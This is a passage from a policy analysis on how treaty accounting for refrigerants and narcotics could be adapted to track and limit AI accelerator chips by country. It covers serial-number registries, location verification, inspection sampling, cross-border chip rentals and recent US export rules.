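Tracing a particular batch of refrigerant is difficult because one kilogram of HFC-32 is the same as any other. Since 2021 Germany has required every seller in the supply chain to provide documents linking HFCs to a quota. The Environmental Investigation Agency proposes also giving each consignment a reference number, perhaps with a QR code that buyers could scan. But the number would be attached to the paperwork or the cylinder rather than the gas, and a trader can refill a cylinder. In 2012 Thai customs seized cylinders labelled HFC-134a that contained an HCFC.

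An accelerator is a single object that keeps its identity for as long as it works. Governments can therefore compare lists of chips instead of totals. Suppose Malaysia reports exporting 50 H100s to country D, with their serial numbers, and D reports importing 47. By the totals, three are missing. When officials compare the lists, however, they find only 45 numbers on both:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| On both lists | 45 |
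| On Malaysia's list only | 5 |
| On country D's list only | 2 |

Five chips have disappeared and two have arrived from somewhere else, so the totals show a shortfall of only three. If the two that arrived appear in another country's export records, officials also know which country to ask next.

Serial numbers would solve several problems that the consumption formula has with traded goods. A chip that leaves Taiwan in December and reaches Texas in January would be listed as in transit. If a factory outside the agreement builds accelerators into servers and sends them back, the chips could be identified by their serial numbers and would not be counted twice. The same applies to a repaired server that returns to its owner. A country would also find it harder to invent exports, because the chips it claims to have sent abroad would have to appear in someone else's records and stop appearing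 in its own data centres.

The MIRI draft treaty and the registries that Belfield and others propose already involve tracking chips. They are meant to record more than a yearly total for each country because enforcing a ban on large training runs, for example, requires knowing which chips are in the same building.

A registry for the consumption formula could be much simpler. Each entry would need a chip's model, its serial number and the country where it is, with a date for each border crossing. A central office could then calculate production (*P*), imports (*M*) and exports (*X*) by counting entries, and governments wouldn't have to compile separate reports. But with such a registry, governments could count the chips in each country directly. The formula would mainly be useful as a cross-check, or for chips that the makers sold before the registry existed.

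#### Proving that a number belongs to a chip

A printed serial number is weak evidence, because someone can copy a label or move it to another machine. A registry would reveal a copied number if two owners reported it at the same time, but not which chip was genuine. It would not reveal that a label was on a worthless board if the real accelerator had gone elsewhere and nobody reported it.

A stronger method uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key in the registry. Because the number changes each time, an old answer can't be reused. A successful check proves that a chip with the right key is connected, provided that nobody has extracted the key, but it doesn't prove where the chip is.

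For that, the inspector can time the answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on the distance:

*d ≤ c × t / 2*

Here *d* is the distance from the inspector's computer to the chip, *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and *t* is the time between question and answer. If the answer takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

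Reply times can establish that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to Beijing, but at many borders they are too imprecise to show which side a chip is on. A chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within 2 milliseconds could be in Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor or a nearby Indonesian island, and its location determines which country's limit it counts towards. Network equipment also delays replies, which widens the area where the chip could be. Inspectors would still have to visit some sites to find out which country a chip was in.

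Proposals in the United States would require location verification for exported AI chips. For export controls, it may be enough to know that a chip is outside a few prohibited countries. The consumption formula is more demanding, because it has to assign every chip to one country.

#### How many chips to inspect

The obvious objection to tracking every chip is cost. The database would be modest, with about 20 million entries by Epoch AI's estimate. Inspections would cost more, but inspectors could choose serial numbers at random and ask to see only those chips.

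Suppose a country claims to have 100,000 accelerators and 1 per cent of them are really somewhere else. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is approximately:

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, or 100 chips, they need to check almost 3,000 for the same confidence. Smaller diversions are therefore much harder to detect, although they also matter less. The method works only if the owner cannot predict which chips will be checked and has no time to bring missing chips back before the visit.

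Matching exports with imports also cannot find chips that never entered the registry. A factory that made 1,000 extra accelerators without numbering them would pass every test, as would a trader who kept older chips off the list. Inspectors would have to monitor the packaging plants of the few companies that can make advanced accelerators. A regulator could compare each plant's output with the wafers and memory it used, allowing for defective parts.

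#### Secrecy and security

Many governments and companies would object to a complete list of where the world's AI chips are. A cloud company's rivals could learn how fast it was expanding, and a country's enemies could use the list to choose targets. The parties to the Montreal Protocol already accept some secrecy in trade data. Under decision XXIV/12, the Protocol's Secretariat has to protect confidential information, and each exporter sees only the part that concerns it.

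A chip agreement could similarly let two trading partners compare serial numbers privately and report only the totals and any mismatch to a central office. If Malaysia and D matched 45 numbers, nobody else would need to see them. But two governments could agree on false lists to conceal a shipment, so neutral inspectors would need the right to examine a sample of the original records.

Location checks raise a separate concern because the chip has to respond to messages from outside. Its owner may fear that the same connection could leak data or let a foreign government switch the chip off. The Chinese government, which is reportedly worried about the H200, would be very unlikely to accept a verification system that only the American manufacturer or government could inspect. The design could be public, and a separate device in the data centre could relay the location-check messages and block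 everything else. Owners would still have to trust that the chip contained nothing beyond the published design, which is very hard to confirm by examining the finished product.

Countries that refused location checks could offer more visits by inspectors instead. Visits would cost more and give less frequent information, but they might be enough for a yearly national total, since the formula depends only on which country each chip was in at the end of December.

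## Chips that stay in use, change hands or are rented abroad

Even perfect trade records would show only how many chips a country gained in a year. A country that bought heavily in the past may gain none this year and still have more computing power than any rival. Yearly consumption is therefore a weaker guide to computing power than it was to CFC emissions.

### Why a yearly figure worked for CFCs

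The preamble to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* states the aim of controlling "total global emissions" of these chemicals. Limiting supply was a workable substitute for measuring emissions because a kilogram of CFC can escape into the air only once, and eventually will unless someone destroys it.

Let *B* be the amount of a chemical held in a country's equipment and storage tanks. If the country doesn't trade filled equipment, then over any period:

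*Emissions = C − ΔB*

Suppose a country consumes 100 tonnes of a chemical a year and its equipment holds 1,000 tonnes, a tenth of which escapes annually. If the country stops consuming the chemical, 100 tonnes still escape the next year, then 90, then 81, and so on until all 1,000 have escaped. Those tonnes already counted as consumption in the years the country acquired them. Consumption can therefore be a very poor measure of emissions in a single year, but the two totals match over several decades.

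An accelerator is different because running it does not use it up, so it keeps performing calculations each year it stays in service. How much a country can compute in a given year therefore depends on its installed stock, meaning all the accelerators in use there.

Take two invented countries that start with no chips. Each installs its purchases at the start of the year, and neither scraps any.

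| | Early builder's consumption | Early builder's stock | Late builder's consumption | Late builder's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 300 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 600 | 200 | 200 |

In Year 3 the early builder reports zero consumption, yet it has three times as many chips as the late builder. Over the three years its chips have done 1,500 unit-years of work (300 + 600 + 600), compared with 200 for the late builder. If an agreement had cut everyone's consumption to zero from Year 3, the early builder would have kept its 600 units and the late builder would have had none. Such a phase-out eventually ends CFC emissions, but for chips it would protect the early builder's lead until its hardware wore out.

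The problem is less obvious while purchases double every year, because the latest year's purchases then make up about half of all the chips a country has ever bought, and consumption follows the stock fairly closely. Once a limit slows the growth in purchases, the stock can grow much faster than consumption. Suppose a country buys 100, 200 and 400 units in three successive years, and the parties then freeze its consumption at 400. If each chip lasts five years, the stock grows from 700 to 1,100, 1,500, 1,800 and then 2,000, where it stays, so the country's computing power almost triples under the freeze.

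A regulator could add up consumption over the years. If proven scrapping counts as destruction, as it does for chemicals, each year's consumption is the change in the number of units in the country:

*Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + Cₜ*

*Kₜ* is the number of chips at the end of year *t*, including any in storage. The starting figure would be difficult to establish because governments would have to count the chips they already had when the agreement began, and public information on where those chips are is very incomplete. Chips that broke down would also stay in the sum for ever unless someone proved they had been destroyed.

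### Used CFCs and second-hand chips

The Protocol doesn't count recycled and reused substances as production, so the same kilogram isn't counted twice. The rule suits chips equally well. A workshop that refurbishes 100 old accelerators doesn't increase the world's supply, so they shouldn't count toward its country's production.

In the United States, the EPA goes further and leaves used substances out of consumption altogether. Exporting 10 tonnes of CFC-12 recovered from scrapped American air conditioners does not lower American consumption, and importing 10 used tonnes does not raise it. This encourages reuse, because buying used refrigerant does not count against anyone's limit.

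Suppose that in Year 4 the early builder sells 400 of its old units to the late builder and imports 400 new ones from Taiwan. All the units have the same performance.

| | Consumption if used chips count | Consumption if they do not | Actual stock at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early builder | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Late builder | 400 | 0 | 600 |

Under the American definition, the late builder reports no consumption while tripling its stock, and the early builder reports 400 units although its stock has not grown. The running totals would also be wrong, putting the early builder at 1,000 units and the late builder at 200 when each has 600.

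An agreement on chips is about who has the computing power, so it should count used chips in imports and exports even though it doesn't count them in production.

Leaving used chips out of the formula would also make the limits easy to evade. Malaysia, with room under its limit, could import 150 new units, run them for a week and sell them to the United States as used. Malaysia's consumption would be 150 and American consumption zero, even though all 150 chips were in the United States. The EPA had to guard against false claims about used chemicals. Its rules provide for approval of individual shipments and define a used substance's "source facility" to include the name, address and telephone number of a contact at the place where it was recovered from equipment. Similar records would expose a chip that had never run, but they would not prevent the Malaysian sales, because those chips would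 really have been used.

Counting used chips lets a rich country renew its hardware without using up its limit, because each old unit it exports makes room for a new one. That is reasonable as long as the weights are right. If the 400 old chips were at the 4,800 performance threshold, they would count as about 121 weighted units, so the early builder could replace them with only that many H100s.

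### Renting across a border

A company can also use chips in another country over a network, without buying or moving them. This is called remote access, and it usually involves renting the chips from a cloud provider. The consumption formula counts them toward the total of the country where they are located.

Chinese companies have had strong reasons to rent, because they could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but appeared able to pay for time on them elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve China.

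One such company, Megaspeed International, is based in Singapore and sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China, though this remains an allegation. Chips that stayed in Malaysia belong in Malaysia's total even if they served Chinese customers, and any that were diverted to China belong in China's.

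Megaspeed may not be unusual. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the US government has accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia.

In a similar hypothetical case, a Singaporean company owns 1,000 units in a Malaysian data centre. It rents 700 to a Chinese AI developer and 300 to Malaysian firms.

| Count by | Units charged |
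|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia 1,000 |
| Owner | Singapore 1,000 |
| User | China 700, Malaysia 300 |

On the formula's count by location, China's consumption is zero, even if the developer trains its best model there and then downloads it.

### What American law now says

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that advice with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

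Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The threshold for computing power is 12 million TPP, or about 758 weighted units. BIS decides applications case by case. Systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

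The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a Malaysian data centre replaces its Malaysian customers with Chinese ones and passes the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country. The operator then needs a licence, although no chips have moved and the consumption formula would not register the change. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That puts the deadline at 17 February 2027.

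BIS also maintains that an older rule, from October 2023, has always covered rentals in which a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A rental can meet one test but not the other. In the invented Malaysian data centre, the Chinese developer's 700 units come to about 11.1 million TPP, just under the new threshold, but they are 70 per cent of the total, so the older rule would apply on BIS's reading. If a data centre with 10,000 units rents 1,000 of them to Chinese companies, the rented share is well under half, but its 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new threshold. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has adopted a similar limit for its own sales and will no longer supply buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

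It is uncertain how well the new rule would survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. According to Baker McKenzie, the bill would give BIS express authority over foreigners' access through a network, including cloud services. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate had still not voted on it in November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

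The November rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it seems to leave a Chinese company free to rent chips located in Texas. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let American cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two members of the House introduced it in June 2026. Reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

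### Location, owner or user

American policy now uses location, ownership and user as bases for control. The November rule applies a location test by requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. It also applies a rough ownership test, exempting recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if their suppliers file monthly reports. Its data centre control depends on who uses the chips. A licensing agency can combine these tests because it decides one transaction at a time. A formula for national totals has to assign each chip to one country or divide it among several by a fixed rule. Otherwise, some chips will be counted twice.

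| Count by | Data needed | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Production, trade and inspection records | Renting chips in a country with room under its limit |
| Owner | Company ownership up to the ultimate parent, and leases | Holding chips through a foreign company, or leasing instead of buying |
| User | Customers and their usage at every data centre | Renting through a foreign intermediary |

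Counting by owner is the weakest option. A bank could buy the 1,000 Malaysian chips and lease them back to the Singaporean company, and they would then be counted in the bank's country even though nothing in the data centre had changed. Deciding who controls a company also requires judgement when several investors own it.

Counting by user comes closest to measuring who benefits, but it is much harder. One chip can serve customers in three countries on the same day, so the count would have to be in hours:

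*Uᵢ = Σ w × hᵢ / 8,760*

Here *w* is a chip's weight, *hᵢ* is the number of hours that users from country *i* rented it, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A developer that rents 12,000 H100s for a month uses about 1,000 unit-years, the same as one that rents 1,000 for a year. The first is more worrying because it can train a much larger model in that month. BIS avoids this problem by measuring the computing power customers can access instead of the hours they use.

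BIS still has to identify the users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must find out whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and whether customers from elsewhere train models for Chinese companies. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. The rule also counts sites that operate as a single pool together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting its chips between buildings. A developer could apparently still rent 700 units from each of five unconnected providers, or 3,500 in all, without passing the threshold at any of them, though it would be difficult to spread a single large training run across them.

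Location is probably the best basis for a binding limit, even though renting leaves a gap. The Malaysian government can send inspectors to a data centre in Malaysia and cut off its electricity, which the Chinese government cannot do. Records are also easier to collect by location. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

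The EPA does not treat shipments to American military bases abroad as exports, so CFCs sent to a base in Japan still count as American consumption. A chip agreement might likewise count chips sent to a data centre on such a base as American, because the host government could not freely inspect the site.

If every country has a limit, renting does not raise the world total, because each chip still counts somewhere, but it does change who benefits. In the earlier three-country example, the late builder has a limit of 500,000 units. If its data centres rent all of them to companies from the large importer, the late builder's allowance has in practice gone to its rival. Its government could stop the rentals, but it could not recover a model that a customer had already trained and downloaded. An agreement could count each chip against the country where it is located and also require data centres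 to report large foreign customers, using a threshold like BIS's. This would require far fewer records than counting every chip by its user.

### A limit that includes stock

Counting by location doesn't address the installed stock, but an older treaty has a formula that does take stock into account. States adopted the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs in New York on 30 March 1961 to control drugs such as morphine without phasing them out altogether. The preamble to the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as amended by the Protocol* (1961) calls their medical use "indispensable for the relief of pain" and asks governments to ensure an adequate supply. The treaty therefore ties supply to estimated needs.

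Article 21 of the Convention, which the United Nations (1964) published in its Treaty Series, limits how much of each drug a country may manufacture and import in a year. The total may not exceed the sum of five quantities:

- the amount consumed for medical and scientific purposes (*Q*)
- the amount used to make other drugs and certain other products (*F*)
- the amount exported (*X*)
- the amount added to stock to bring it up to the level in the country's estimate (*A*)
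- the amount acquired for special purposes (*Z*)

Governments send their estimates to the International Narcotics Control Board, including the stock they plan to hold on 31 December. With *P* for manufacture and *M* for imports, the rule is:

*P + M ≤ Q + F + X + A + Z*

Moving exports to the left gives:

*P + M − X ≤ Q + F + A + Z*

The left side is now the Montreal Protocol's consumption formula, before the deductions for destruction and feedstock. For the right side, the Protocol uses a percentage of a past year's figure, while the Convention uses a sum that depends on current needs and on how much the country already has.

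The Convention's definitions would not work for chips without a change. A drug counts as consumed once someone supplies it for retail sale, medical use or research, and the official stock excludes what pharmacies and hospitals hold. On the same terms, an accelerator would be consumed on delivery to a data centre and would then disappear from the account. For chips, "consumed" has to mean scrapped, and "stock" has to include every unit in the country. Leaving out *F* and *Z*, the rule becomes:

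*P + M ≤ D + X + (K\* − K₀)*

*D* is the number of units scrapped, *K₀* is the stock at the start of the year, and *K\** is the highest stock allowed at the end.

Take the early builder at the end of Year 3, before any second-hand sales. It has 600 units and makes none. Suppose that its ceiling for the end of Year 4 is 700, and that during the year it scraps 50 units and exports 80. It may import 50 + 80 + 100 = 230:

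| | Units |
|---|---|
| Stock at start of Year 4 | 600 |
| Imports | +230 |
| Exports | −80 |
| Scrapped | −50 |
| **Stock at end of Year 4** | **700** |

The Protocol's formula gives the early builder a consumption of 150 for the same year, or 100 once it proves that it destroyed the 50 scrapped units. Neither figure measures its stock, which is 700 units. If the ceiling on that stock stayed at 600, the country could import only 130 units, enough to replace those it scrapped or sold. That would freeze its computing power, whereas a freeze on consumption would still let it grow.

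Setting the ceilings would be the hardest part. Doctors can estimate how much morphine their patients need, but there is no comparable limit to how much computing power a government might want. Each government would have an incentive to submit a high estimate, so the parties would have to negotiate the ceilings, and the dispute over base years would become a dispute over ceilings. The early builder would want each party's ceiling set at its existing stock, which would hold the early builder at 600 units and the late builder at 200. The late builder would want equal ceilings. If both were set at 600, it could import 400 units, while the early builder could only replace old ones.

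The Convention's remedy for a breach would also be weak for chips. If a country makes and imports too much of a drug in one year, the Board deducts any excess left at the end of the year from the amount the country may make and import the next year. Surplus morphine can be stored and used in place of those later supplies, but a hundred surplus accelerators could train models for a year before the deduction took effect. A chip agreement would therefore have to require the owner to switch them off at once. A more useful rule in the Convention lets the Board notify exporting states when a country's purchases exceed its estimate. Those states must then stop sales to it for the rest of the year, with a few exceptions. Taiwan could apply the same rule to an importer that had reached its ceiling.

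False claims of scrapping are a new risk. If the early builder claimed to have scrapped 50 units but kept them running, it could import 50 replacements and have 750 units while reporting 700. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction and record the serial numbers.

A stock account leaves out computing power rented abroad, even if the stock is reported honestly. If companies from the early builder, which has 700 units, rent 300 more in another country, they can use up to 1,000 units, but their own country's account still shows 700.
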